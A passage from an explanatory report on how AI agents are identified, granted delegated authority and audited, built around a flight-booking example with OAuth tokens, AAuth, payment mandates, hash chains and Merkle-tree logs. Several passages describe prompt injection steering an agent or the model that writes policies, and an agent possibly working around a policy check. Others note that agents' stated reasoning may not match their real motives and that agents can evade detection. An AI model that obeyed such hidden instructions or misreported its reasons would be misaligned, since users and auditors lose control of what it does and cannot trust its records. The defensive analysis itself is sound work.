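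Flanagan separates authority from identity. An airline, for example, may need proof that someone authorized the agent to spend $400, but it can often verify this without knowing who that person is. Services may also want names because agents that compare prices and buy without seeing advertisements threaten some of their business models.

A record can link an agent to a person without revealing that person's identity to every service, which makes the positions easier to reconcile. One proposal would give each service a different identifier for the same person, so that an airline and a pharmacy cannot match their records. The Chinese system gives each organization a different reference for the person, but the agent has one public identifier everywhere, so the airline and the pharmacy could still combine their records on the agent. If the agent books appointments for a single household, the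 content of the bookings alone may reveal whose agent it is. SIC can also connect all of a person's agents to one pseudonym. A separate reference for each agent would prevent this, but He and colleagues say it would complicate revocation and tracing.

Disclosing identities only after an incident protects people from curious businesses, but it makes victims depend on the authorities. A defrauded traveler could not find out the other party's name and would have to persuade an authority to start a trace. The system does not notify the person being traced. SIC and the ministry may each log their own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the logs to check a whole trace. He and colleagues also warn of function creep, in which authorities first use tracing for serious crime and later for minor infractions or routine surveillance. They conclude that such a system is defensible only where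 courts or other bodies credibly constrain the tracing authority, and decline to judge whether China meets that condition.

European digital identity wallets let users decide which facts about themselves to reveal. This suits people who fear the state more than they fear companies. But a user can choose to reveal nothing, which leaves anyone harmed by the user's agent with no one to pursue.

Services can also reserve stronger checks for riskier actions. An airline could allow anonymous fare searches, require proof of authority to hold a seat, and require a traceable link to a person before selling an expensive ticket. In the Chinese system, each service decides whether to demand a proof, and He and colleagues discuss checking once per session, at each call or for every message. More frequent checks tie more actions to an agent but also leave a more detailed trail of its activity. Matching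 checks to risk seems the most practical of the replies, because most requests never lead to a legal claim. But services must judge risk in advance, and a series of harmless-looking searches could still be part of a fraud.

### When the link leads nowhere

Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and run an agent on a private computer. The user then deals with the airline without a deployer in between. The draft AI AGENT Act would cover this case by counting people who run agents for themselves as providers, who would have to register. But the duty applies only to agents that use the platforms' dedicated interfaces. DWT points out that the bill does not address an agent that controls the user's browser and enters a website "as" the user. A service can refuse agents that have no verified link to a responsible person or company only if it can tell that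 the visitor is an agent.

Stolen and rented identities are harder to detect because they may pass every check. A fraudster can pay someone to pass the face check and then use agents in that person's name. He et al. expect a black market in verified accounts, as with earlier real-name systems. Their system makes this fraud cheaper because it verifies each person only once and then lets them link any number of agents. A new face check for each agent would raise the fraudster's costs, but honest users would have to repeat it too. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) lists AI-enhanced identity fraud by North Korea among the attacks already in use. A trace would lead to the person whose identity was used, so investigators would still have to find the fraudster.

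Shell companies create a similar problem for registries and company identifiers. A company with an empty bank account and a paid stand-in as director can still be validly registered. If self-attestation were enough for access under the AI AGENT Act draft, such a company might operate for months before anyone evaluated it. Credentials that also identify the people authorized to act for a company would give investigators another lead, though those people could be stand-ins too.

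An operator can also disappear after registering honestly. Suppose the start-up behind the traveler's assistant goes bankrupt while copies of its agent keep running on prepaid servers. The registry still lists the right company, but nobody there answers, and automated software may keep renewing the agent's credentials. A registry could require operators to reconfirm their details regularly and suspend those that don't respond. In the Chinese system, SIC can cut off a person's agents without learning the person's name, although its rules require a formal request from an authorized government agency. He et al. don't specify which agencies may ask, how an owner could appeal, or whether blocklisting cancels existing credentials or only prevents new ones, in which case the abandoned agent could keep booking flights.

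## How authority is delegated to an agent and limited

An airline may know which agent is calling and which company is responsible for it without knowing whether the traveler authorized the purchase. The traveler can delegate authority to an agent in two ways, which leave very different records.

Under *impersonation*, the agent acts as the traveler. Sharing a password is the crudest way to do this, but a token can have the same effect. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the IETF standard RFC 8693, defines impersonation as giving one party the rights of another within some context, so that a service receiving the token cannot tell the two apart. Every log entry names the traveler, even if the token expires after five minutes. Under *delegation*, the agent keeps its own identity and the token names both parties. The airline's log then shows that an agent bought the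 seat with the traveler's authority, so a traveler who disputes the purchase can at least show that the agent made it.

### How the traveler grants access

OAuth lets the traveler give an agent limited access without giving it a password. Suppose the traveler has an account with the booking agency. The agency runs an *authorization server*, a program that checks approvals and issues tokens. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a standard procedure for this case:

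1. The travel assistant sends the traveler's browser to the agency's authorization server with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. The traveler signs in there, preferably with a passkey, and approves or refuses the request.
3. If the traveler approves, the server sends the browser back to the assistant with a one-time code.
4. The assistant authenticates itself with its own credential and trades the code for an access token.
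5. The assistant presents the token when it calls the agency's booking service, which checks the issuer, the intended recipient, the permissions and the expiry time.

The fourth step matters because someone who copies the code from the browser can't use it without the assistant's credential. The permissions in the token are its *scope*, a list of short strings such as "flights:search". Each service defines its own strings and their meanings.

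Some requests need a fresh approval. The authorization server can refuse an expensive booking until the traveler confirms it, for example through a notification on their phone. Under the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, a "yes" in the agent's own chat window counts only once the agent has turned it into an approval that the authorization server issues and other parties can verify. Kasselman and colleagues concede that the existing protocol for such notifications fits poorly when the need for approval arises in the middle of a task.

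### Exchanging one token for another

The assistant's token works at the agency, but the agency's agent needs a token for the airline. Kasselman and colleagues advise against forwarding a received token in cases like this, because forwarding makes theft more likely and lets a thief move on to other systems.

The agent can use token exchange instead. It sends an authorization server the token it received, which represents the traveler, and a second token that proves its own identity. It requests a new token and states where and for what purpose it wants to use it. The server checks both tokens, applies its policy and issues the new one. If the agent leaves out the second token, the server has no basis for naming it as the actor, so the exchange can only produce impersonation. In one example from Jones and colleagues, the new token lasts a minute.

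The token that the agency's agent presents to the airline might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.agency.example",
  "aud": "https://booking.airline.example",
  "sub": "traveler-4821",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agency-sales-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "travel-assistant" }
  },
  "scope": "flights:search flights:book",
  "max_price_usd": 400,
  "exp": 1796398200
}
```

The first "sub" (subject) is the traveler, whose authority the agents are using. The outer "act" (actor) is the agency's agent, which is making the request, and the inner "act" is the travel assistant that called that agent. The "iss" field names the issuer, and "aud" names the only service that should accept the token. The expiry time is given in seconds since 1970 and corresponds to 3:30 p.m. UTC on December 4, 2026.

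RFC 8693 has no field for a spending limit, so "max_price_usd" is made up for this example. The agency and the airline would have to agree on its name and on whether it includes taxes and baggage fees. The airline's software could ignore a field it didn't recognize and sell the business-class seat anyway.

Agents can also accidentally request more authority than they need. A request that names several services and several permissions covers every permission at every service. An agent that wants to book a flight but only look at hotels could gain the right to book both if it combines them in one request. Jones and colleagues therefore advise limiting what each request includes, especially the number of services.

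### How authority should narrow along a chain

In a sound delegation chain, each step passes on no more than it received. If k numbers the steps, the rule is:

- scope(k+1) ⊆ scope(k), so the next agent gets no permission that the previous one lacked.
- expiry(k+1) ≤ expiry(k), so the next agent's authority ends no later.

A spending limit should follow the same pattern. In the flight case, a sound chain could look like this:

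| Step | Agent receiving authority | Scope | Limit | Expiry (UTC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Travel assistant | search, hold, book | $400 | 4:00 p.m. |
| 2 | Agency's agent | search, book | $400 | 3:30 p.m. |
| 3 | Airline's agent | book | $380 | 3:05 p.m. |

The agency's agent found a seat for $380, so it passes on permission to book and a spending limit just high enough to pay for the seat. A limit of $1,900 would fail the comparison with step 2, and so would permission to change the passenger's name, which nobody in the chain has. A token valid until midnight would also fail, because it would let the airline's agent buy a seat hours after the traveler's own grant had ended. Because every step must pass the same test, no agent can get more authority than the traveler gave the first one, however long the chain is.

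The rule limits each token but not the total across tokens. If the assistant gives two agencies' agents $400 each, both chains are valid and the traveler may pay $800 for two flights. To prevent this, somebody has to keep a running total or limit the permission to one purchase.

Comparing scopes is also harder than the table suggests. The agency may have a single "book" permission while the airline has separate permissions for reserving, ticketing and charging a card. Someone has to establish how the two sets of permissions correspond before a server can check whether one scope falls within the other.

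RFC 8693 suggests limited scopes and short lifetimes for tokens to reduce abuse, but leaves the details to each deployment. When one token is exchanged for another, the old token's expiry time may influence the new one's, but revoking the old token does not generally cancel the new one.

Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Protocol*, goes further and rejects the strict subset rule for scopes, but still requires that no later token outlast an earlier one. Hardt edited the original OAuth 2.0 standard and is now proposing a separate protocol for agents. Hardt objects that the subset rule would block a flight sale, because the booking service has to ask a payment processor to charge a card, which neither the traveler nor the first agent could do directly.

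This example is a weaker objection to the rule if the booking company charges the card under its own agreement with the processor. The company then needs only the traveler's approval of the purchase and the amount, and those can still narrow at each step. But the token would have to keep the traveler's authority separate from the company's, which a simple list of permissions does not do. Hardt instead relies on the receiving service's policy and on a server that represents the traveler and evaluates each step separately.

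### Earlier agents and other companies

The sample token shows the airline that the travel assistant started the chain, but the airline must not use this to decide whether to grant access. RFC 8693 requires a service to base that decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". If the airline had banned the travel assistant for fraud, it would have to disregard the ban when the same assistant sent a request through the agency. An investigator could still read the history afterwards.

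The airline also has to trust that the agency's server, which issued the token, recorded the assistant correctly and left nobody out of the history. One signature covers all the fields, and the assistant has not signed its own entry. Trusting the server is reasonable inside one company, where the same people run the servers and read the logs. The airline has less reason to trust it if the agency might owe the refund.

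Acting across one company boundary is becoming easier for agents. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the agency's agent first exchange its token at the agency's own authorization server for a signed grant addressed to the airline's authorization server. The agent then presents the grant to the airline's server, which issues it a new token. The IETF's steering group had approved the draft standard for this method by June 2026, and it was awaiting publication, according to *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026). The two companies must still agree to trust each other's servers.

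Longer delegation chains also need rules for recording which actors were involved. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that RFC 8693 allows nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating the chain over several exchanges. It proposes six sets of rules, which differ partly in how much of the chain a recipient can see. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds that token formats also do not represent delegated actors consistently or classify them by type. Because of these gaps, two companies can both follow the standard and still misread each other's chains.

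The parties also have conflicting interests in disclosure. The airline might want the whole chain in case of a dispute, while the agency may prefer not to reveal which assistants bring it customers, and the traveler may not want the airline to know which assistant they use. Hardt removed the chain from the tokens, arguing that a service has no relationship with agents further up the chain and cannot evaluate them. The traveler's server keeps the history instead. This is better for privacy, but in a dispute, the agency and the airline would both need a record held by the traveler's server.

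### A framework with three linked tokens

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, published in January 2025, proposes giving the receiving service more information. It builds on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that lets people sign in to one site through an account at another. The company that runs the login is the *OpenID provider*. The traveler signs in with the provider, registers the agent there and then issues the agent a delegation.

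The airline can check three tokens. The *user's ID token* identifies the traveler and is the kind that everyday logins already use. The *agent-ID token* identifies the agent and can describe its abilities, its limitations and its relationship to other systems. The *delegation token* connects the two by including references to both, such as their hashes, so the match fails if a thief attaches the traveler's delegation to a different agent. It also states what the agent may do and until when, and it can include the agent's goal and an address where services can record what happened.

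The traveler signs the delegation token personally, whereas in RFC 8693 an authorization server issues the token that names both parties. A personal signature is better evidence that the traveler agreed, but it requires ordinary users, or software acting for them, to look after signing keys.

The paper uses a medical example to explain why an agent should declare its limitations. A physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials, and the portal gives it every record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can only read text, so it recommends a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the agent-ID token had listed the limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

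For permissions, the framework separates resources from tasks. Ordinary software can easily enforce read-only access to a folder, because it can check each attempt to open or change a file. A task such as "draft a financial report" has no fixed list of operations. The paper therefore recommends exact rules about resources as the foundation, with instructions in plain language as guidance on top. The user does not have to write the rules:

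1. The user writes that the agent may read and change the "projectAlpha" directories but must stay out of financial folders.
2. A language model turns this into a formal policy that lists the permitted directories and explicitly denies access to "financials2023".
3. The user reviews the policy, corrects it if necessary and approves it.

Conventional access-control software then applies the policy. Someone who tricks the agent with a hidden instruction still cannot make that software open the financial folder. The same method can work between agents. If a project agent asks an accounting agent for data, the accounting agent replies with its exact reading of the permission, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset. The project agent or the user then approves and logs that reading.

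The translation is the weakest part. A model might fail to identify a folder called "Q3 review" as containing salaries, and a user reading several pages of rules might miss it too. The paper acknowledges that users can overlook errors, and that attackers could use prompt injection to make the translating model write an overly permissive policy. A policy can also become outdated as people add new folders. Asking the user about every unclear case would help only until the user started approving requests without reading them.

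Users may also have to sign in separately for each service, and the OpenID provider can observe which services a person's agents visit. The paper considers a more private alternative, W3C Verifiable Credentials, which are signed statements that a holder can present without going through a central provider. But existing software handles renewal and revocation less well for these credentials than for OpenID Connect.

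The paper reports no implementation or experiment. Its four use cases are hypothetical: an agent that browses and pays online, a data analyst with read-only access, an agent that runs commands on a remote machine, and a pair of agents that split logistics and finances. It leaves the accuracy of the translation to future work. The tokens build on protocols that have been in use for years, so the case for them is fairly strong even without a test. The paper gives no comparable evidence that people can safely approve policies written by a model.

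### Two unrelated proposals called AAuth

Hardt's AAuth gives the traveler a *person server*, a service of the traveler's choosing that handles consent and keeps a record of what the agent asked for. Every running copy of an agent has its own key and signs every request. In one of the protocol's five modes, a booking would go like this:

1. The travel assistant gets a token from the person server that identifies the traveler to the airline under a pseudonym. It grants no permissions.
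2. The assistant presents this token to the airline, which returns a signed description of the access that the booking requires.
3. The assistant takes the description to the person server and can add a justification. The server may ask the traveler, who can question the agent before deciding.
4. The person server issues a token for that access, and the assistant uses it at the airline.

The airline's signature in the second step prevents an attacker from substituting another service while the traveler is deciding. The person server can also compare the request with a *mission*, a plain-language description of the job that the traveler approved at the start.

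A mission can include a list of approved tools, but Hardt does not treat it as a control. Nobody outside the agent's own software can observe which local tools it uses, so the list only helps people notice departures afterwards. The protocol's hard limits apply to remote services. Sub-agents have tighter rules. They cannot create further sub-agents, and they must get every permission through the agent that launched them.

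The person server collects a great deal of information about the traveler, much as an OpenID provider would, but the traveler can choose who runs it or run it at home. As of September 25, 2026, the proposal was an individual draft in its eleventh revision, with no formal standing at the IETF. The .NET, Python and Java implementations that Hardt lists are all exploratory. *Mission Architecture on AAuth*, a blog post that compares the protocol with a way of adding missions to OAuth, describes both as early-stage proposals.

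The other AAuth is for customer-service agents that people reach by phone or text message, where there is no browser for the usual OAuth approval. Rosenberg and White (2025), in *AAuth*, observe that companies have typically given such bots an account with access to every customer's data. If the language model gets a customer's identity wrong, it can send a prescription to the wrong patient. Under AAuth, the agent asks the customer for several personal details, such as full name, date of birth and the last digits of a Social Security number. An authorization server issues a token only if all the details match, and the token covers only that customer.

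This works against invented details because most combinations don't match any customer. If the model changes April 3 to March 4, the server will probably find no match and refuse. It protects much less against a caller who has stolen another customer's details, since those match. Rosenberg and White also left part of the central procedure "to be filled in", and their draft expired in April 2026.

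### Transaction tokens and payment mandates

An access token usually works for many transactions, so passing it around is risky. Inside the airline, one booking may involve separate programs for seats, prices and payments. If each program receives the access token, a thief who finds it in a crash report could start a new purchase for a larger amount. Inside the airline, a *transaction token* therefore replaces the access token. It contains the details of one transaction, such as the amount and a unique number, and the programs will not accept it for another transaction or a different amount.

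The format in *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) is designed for use within one trusted domain, so it protects the airline's internal steps better than the step from the agency to the airline. By August the IETF's OAuth working group had reached consensus on the draft and aimed to send it to the steering group in December 2026. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adapts the format to name both the agent and its principal. That draft is an individual proposal from May and expires on November 23.

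Payment mandates apply a similar idea to the buyer's consent. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, a mandate is a signed statement of what the user agreed to buy. If the traveler is present, they approve a particular flight at a particular price. If they want the agent to buy later, they sign conditions in advance, such as a maximum price and a time window, and the agent may complete the purchase once it finds a match. The merchant and the payment company then have evidence of the user's approval, which an ordinary card number does not provide.

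Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa's Intelligent Commerce, both announced in April 2025, replace the card number with a token for the agent's use, on which the cardholder can set limits. The token mainly restricts what the agent can spend, so a mandate is better evidence of what the traveler wanted. Neither determines who bears the loss if the traveler disputes the charge.

### Purchases that are permitted but unwanted

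Suppose the assistant buys a ticket for $395, within its $400 limit and before its token expires. The purchase passes every check, but the flight stops overnight and arrives after the meeting the traveler planned to attend, so the ticket is useless to them.

Adding fields for the latest arrival time and maximum number of stops would catch this particular mistake, but the next flight might land at an airport two hours from the city. People leave most of their wishes unstated because another person would understand them. In Hardt's example of a $10,000 flight for a weekend trip, a policy engine can check whether the agent has permission to buy the ticket, but whether the purchase is reasonable depends on the purpose of the trip. According to Hardt, earlier attempts to express such judgments in a shared machine-readable language failed to spread because organizations could not agree on what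 the permissions meant.

The proposals leave this judgment to different parties. Kasselman and colleagues expect the agent to work out which permissions a task requires before requesting them, but leave the method outside the scope of their draft. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* proposes that a model write the rules and a person check them. Hardt proposes that the person server show the traveler or an automated supervisor each request, along with the mission and the agent's earlier actions.

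An automated supervisor would interrupt the traveler less often, but it might accept the agent's mistaken reasons, especially if most of its information about the flight comes from the agent. The traveler could be misled in the same way. Hardt therefore requires consent screens to visibly separate information from the service and information from the agent, so that the traveler can compare the airline's arrival time with the agent's claim that the flight is suitable. If the traveler approves without looking, the spending limit still caps the loss at $400.

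## Keeping records of what agents do

A traveler may dispute a ticket weeks after buying it. By then the tokens have expired, and the copies of the agents that handled the booking have shut down. The traveler, the agency and the airline can rely only on records made during the booking.

### What a useful record contains

An audit record describes one action, approval or delegation. Seven pieces of information make it useful in a dispute:

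| Information | In the flight case | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The agency's sales agent, and which copy of it | Investigators don't know which agent to examine |
| Principal | The traveler | The purchase looks like the agency's own |
| Permission | A token for searching and booking, valid until 3:30 p.m. | Nobody can check whether the agent exceeded its authority |
| Action | A request for a business-class seat at $1,900 | The record shows contact with the airline but not what the agent asked for |
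| Result | The airline issued the ticket | A refused request looks the same as a sale |
| Time | 3:01 p.m. | Nobody can tell whether the token was still valid |
| Earlier step | The assistant's request to the agency | Nothing connects the purchase to the traveler's instruction |

The link to the earlier step also shows the order of events when clocks disagree. For example, if the airline's clock runs slow, its record may have an earlier time than the request that caused it.

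A log can record an action without enough detail to reconstruct it. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that lists a database query but omits what the agent searched for and what came back. They also describe an agent that tries to send an email, triggers a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log has only the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules or worked around them. If the approval is missing from the log, it may never have happened, or the software may have failed to record it. Markers at the start and end of each phase might resolve this ambiguity, but Nian and colleagues treat it as an open problem.

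Existing logs can hold much of this information. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, shows an entry from CloudTrail, the activity log of Amazon's cloud service, that names an engineer, the coding agent on the engineer's laptop and the agent's session. Coding agents include session numbers in the settings they pass to programs they start. A helper program reads those settings and reports them when it requests access to the cloud, and a feature of Apple's operating system lets the receiving server verify that nobody has altered the helper. If an agent deletes a storage folder, the company can later find the conversation in which it did so.

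Steele calls the detection "best-effort" because a malicious agent could start a program without the settings that reveal an agent, and so pass for the engineer. The entry records the kind of evidence behind the agent's name, so a reader can see how weak it is. The project is a demonstration, and Steele did not closely review its AI-written code.

### Who writes which record

The CloudTrail entry covers one company's systems, while the architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz (version of September 7, 2026) is for chains that cross several companies. In this architecture, software on the user's side records instructions and approvals, agents record their actions and delegations, and services record the requests they receive. A service must record each request as it arrived, whatever the agent reports about it, so the airline's record can contradict the agency's.

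The draft proposes four types of record. *Interaction records* hold prompts, replies, approvals and refusals. *Action records* hold calls to tools and services, and *delegation records* show who passed which authority to whom. *Authorization transition records* hold changes in permissions, such as a new approval or a revocation. By replaying these changes in order, an auditor can work out what an agent was allowed to do at any moment.

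For the flight, the traveler's side might write this interaction record:

```
{
  "event_id": "int-001",
  "trace_id": "trip-77",
  "parent_id": null,
  "timestamp": "2026-12-04T14:50:00Z",
  "type": "interaction",
  "actor": "traveler-4821",
  "instruction": "Book a cheap flight for next Friday, $400 at most"
}
```

The travel assistant then hands the task to the agency's agent and writes a delegation record:

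```
{
  "event_id": "del-002",
  "trace_id": "trip-77",
  "parent_id": "int-001",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-04T14:52:00Z",
  "type": "delegation",
  "delegator": "travel-assistant",
  "delegatee": "agency-sales-agent",
  "scope": ["flights:search", "flights:book"],
  "constraints": { "expires_at": "2026-12-04T15:30:00Z" }
}
```

The airline records the purchase:

```
{
  "event_id": "act-003",
  "trace_id": "trip-77",
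  "parent_id": "del-002",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-04T15:01:00Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": "agency-sales-agent",
  "on_behalf_of": "traveler-4821",
  "action": { "operation": "book", "cabin": "business",
              "price_usd": 1900, "refundable": false },
  "authorization": { "scope": ["flights:book"] },
  "outcome": "success"
}
```

All three records share a "trace_id", and each "parent_id" points to the step before. An auditor can start from the ticket and follow the links back to the instruction. The $400 limit is in the traveler's record but missing from the delegation, so it disappeared when the assistant passed on the task. This narrows the dispute but doesn't settle who owes the refund.

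The field names follow the draft's samples, which Kühlewind and Birkholz describe as placeholders. This example adds the instruction, cabin, price, refund terms and outcome. The draft's sample action record has no field for the result, and a final standard would need one.

The shared identifiers are part of what the draft calls the *audit context*, which travels with each request in either the access token or a header (a line of information sent with a web request). No central computer matches up the records, so the trail depends on every party passing the context on. When Kühlewind and Birkholz circulated a charter for this work in May, an engineer named Sweeney asked how a delegation chain would stay linked if one step used cookies or API keys instead of OAuth. An agency that calls the airline with an API key could still put the context in a header, but it would have no signed token to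 back it up.

The parties also need somewhere to keep the records. Kühlewind and Birkholz separate the *audit store* from the agent, because an agent's own notes will not by themselves convince an outsider. They also allow a cheaper arrangement in which each agent has its own store and sends copies of its records to the other agent's store. This requires more trust in the companies involved, but the airline would at least hold copies that the agency cannot change.

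Two further protections are optional and can be used separately or together. *Attestation* gives evidence of where a record came from, ranging from the agent's own signature to a hardware-backed statement of which software was running. A *transparency log* is an append-only public or shared log that issues a receipt for each record, so nobody can later deny that the record existed. However, a later passage in the draft has all consequential records go through both.

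### The AUDIT session and competing formats

The architecture is still an individual proposal. In May, Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF for a session aimed at forming a working group, with Birkholz and Microsoft's Pam Dingle as fellow proponents. Kühlewind listed existing standards for delegation, attestation and transparency logs that the group could adapt, and proposed only one entirely new piece, a data model for the records. The IETF declined the request on July 6.

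The session was a "birds of a feather" meeting, held at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. The IETF uses these sessions to find out whether a subject has enough interest and a clear enough scope for a working group. The agenda set aside 40 of the 90 minutes for the proposed charter and excluded presentations of draft solutions. It listed use cases for consumers, for companies setting up cloud services, and for auditing audio and text. Flanagan mentions the session as one of several at the meeting on identifying agents. It is unclear whether a working group will follow. Such a session cannot adopt a standard, and the IETF's steering group has to approve any new group's charter.

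*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes another record format. It requires eleven fields in every record, including the agent's identifier and software version, the type of action, the outcome, and a hash of the previous record. Unlike the sample from Kühlewind and Birkholz, it records outcomes, but none of its required or general optional fields identifies the principal, so an airline using the format would have to add one. Sharif wrote it with European logging duties in mind, and that version expired on September 29.

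*The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) focuses more on proving compliance to a regulator and defines a package of records for outside inspection. Its May version expired on November 24.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

A record is poor evidence if the agency can quietly edit it after a complaint. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. For each entry, the log stores

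h(i) = H(record(i), h(i−1)),

where H is the hash function and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on the entire history up to that point. Suppose the agency keeps a log with four entries:

| i | record(i) | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Traveler asks for a cheap flight, $400 at most | h(1) = H(record(1), h(0)) |
| 2 | Assistant passes the task to the agency's agent | h(2) = H(record(2), h(1)) |
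| 3 | Agency's agent requests business class at $1,900 | h(3) = H(record(3), h(2)) |
| 4 | Airline issues the ticket | h(4) = H(record(4), h(3)) |

After the complaint, someone at the agency changes record 3 to "economy at $380". An auditor recomputes H(record(3), h(2)) and gets a value that differs from the stored h(3). If the person who changed the record also replaced h(3), the mismatch appears at h(4) instead, because the airline's entry depends on the original h(3). With a 256-bit hash, finding a false record that produces the original h(3) would take around 2^256 attempts.

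The auditor has to feed exactly the same characters into H as the agency did. Software often writes the same data with different spacing or a different order of fields, and either would change the hash. Sharif therefore requires a standard way of writing out each record before hashing it.

Each record in Sharif's format contains the hash of the previous one. This catches the same edits, except in the last record, because no later record contains its hash. The airline's ticket could be changed without detection until another entry followed, unless the log also used Sharif's optional signatures.

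Removing entries from the end is harder to detect. If the agency deletes record 4 and h(4), the remaining entries still match their hashes, and nothing in them shows that a fourth record existed. Sharif's sessions end with a closing record, so its absence is a warning sign. But a crash would also leave the session without one, and someone able to write valid entries could add a new closing record after record 3.

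An editor who changes record 3 can also recompute h(3) and then h(4), so that the false log passes every check. Signatures stop an intruder who lacks the signing key, but if the agency holds the key, it can sign the altered entries as validly as it signed the originals.

To prevent this, the agency has to give copies of its hashes to someone else. If it sends h(4) to the airline at 3:05 p.m., it can no longer rewrite any of the four records undetected, because the new chain would end in a different value. A recipient who also notes the number of entries can detect missing ones. The agency can still falsify entries before it sends their hash, so if it sends hashes once a day, it has up to a day to do so.

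Nian and colleagues rank log protection on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. The top level lets a third party check the log without relying on the system that wrote it. But a company that reaches this level can still rewrite its own log, because the level does not require anyone outside the company to hold a hash.

When several parties hold hashes, they can also catch a company that keeps two versions of its records. The agency could show the traveler and the airline different chains, both correctly signed, but the two would find that the final hashes differed if they compared them. A transparency log guards against this more systematically by giving every reader the same history. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend registering records with several such logs if one might be compromised.

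### Proving one entry in a log of a million

Suppose the agency has a million entries and the traveler wants proof that one of them is in the log. With a hash chain, the traveler would need every entry after that one to recompute the final hash. This is slow, and it could expose other customers' bookings.

A *Merkle tree* arranges the hashes so that the proof is much shorter. For the four records above, the log first hashes each record separately to get L1, L2, L3 and L4. It then combines them in pairs:

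- A = H(L1, L2)
- B = H(L3, L4)
- root = H(A, B)

The agency deposits only the root with others. To prove that record 3 is in the log, it gives the traveler the record, L4 and A. The traveler computes L3 from the record, combines it with L4 to get B, combines A with B, and compares the result with the deposited root. If the agency had altered record 3, the result would not match.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the log adds only one level. A proof for a log with 2^20 entries (about a million) therefore needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The traveler receives only hashes, so the other customers' records stay private.

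A log's operator can use the same structure to prove that it has only added entries. If the airline holds yesterday's root, the agency can supply a small set of hashes showing that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. Neither proof shows that the log is complete, because the agency can produce a valid tree even if it never entered the booking.

### Experiments on recording and recovery

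Nian and colleagues tested separate parts of an audit system in three experiments, using their own tools. The most direct test of record-keeping used Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs. Aegis scans the call's arguments for signs of risk, applies the deployer's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. In each case it writes a signed, hash-chained record with the tool's name, the arguments, the output, the time and the decision.

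Aegis supported 14 agent frameworks and blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set, which included prompt injection and data theft. It wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Across 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice. This is strong evidence that detailed records need not slow agents down. The attack results are weaker evidence of security, because 48 chosen examples are a poor test of how Aegis would handle an attacker who studies it and adapts. Its records identify the agent that made the call but only part of the delegation chain, so they would not reliably connect the airline's sale to the traveler.

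Another experiment used an automated scanner to look for security flaws in the code of six well-known open-source agent projects, on the reasoning that an insecure system is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. The scanner reported 617 findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% involved tools that accepted unchecked input from the model. These findings are only warnings, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone could audit the projects, so its link to record-keeping is plausible but indirect.

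The remaining experiment tested what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. The method, implicit execution tracing, slightly shifts each agent's choice of words according to a secret key. This leaves a statistical pattern in the text that an auditor with the keys can use to estimate which agent wrote each passage. In groups of four to six agents arranged as a chain, star or tree, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model produces) to the right agent.

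When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, the method scored between 21.5% and 24.5% on agent-level attribution, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. A random guess among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, although the other methods' very low scores suggest that the measure is stricter than picking one name from a list. Either way, attribution at this level would be weak evidence in a dispute over a refund. The method also requires the deployer to add the signal while the agent is writing, so an auditor cannot use it on an agent whose operator did not do this. The study did not test the method against an attacker who deliberately removes the signal.

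Nian and colleagues acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their case. They have not audited any deployed system from start to verdict, and they did not examine any commercial agents.

### False entries and unreliable explanations

A hash chain cannot detect a record that was false when it was written. If the agency's software writes "economy" while its agent asks for business class, every hash and signature will still be correct. Attestation can show that the logging software was the approved version, but approved software will also record false information that another program gives it.

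Independent records are the best available answer. The agency may omit the business-class request, but the airline's own record will contain it, so an auditor who compares the two will find the discrepancy. A gate like Aegis also helps, because the agent doesn't choose which of its calls to report. But the gate records only the calls that pass through it, so it misses any that an agent makes to the airline by another route. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture does not handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all collude. In the flight case, the agency and the airline might both want the record of the request gone.

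Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave room for this text in their interaction records, and Sharif has an optional field for a hash of it. However, the model generates this explanation just as it generates other text, and nothing guarantees that it describes what caused the choice. The agency's agent might write that it chose business class because economy was full, when the deciding factor was a hidden instruction on a web page.

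An auditor can check part of the agent's explanation against other records, such as the airline's seat inventory. Even if economy was full, that may not be why the agent chose business class. A better test is to run the agent many times with the web page and many times without it, and compare how often it chooses business class. The test requires the same model and its complete input. Sharif's format makes the model's identifier optional and keeps only a hash of the input, so the deployer would have to store the full input elsewhere, along with the identifier if the record omits it.

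Many questions in a dispute do not depend on the agent's reasons. Nian and colleagues restrict audits to rules a machine can check, which makes the verdicts more reliable but leaves out many of the cases where people most want an explanation.

### Cost and the privacy of stored prompts

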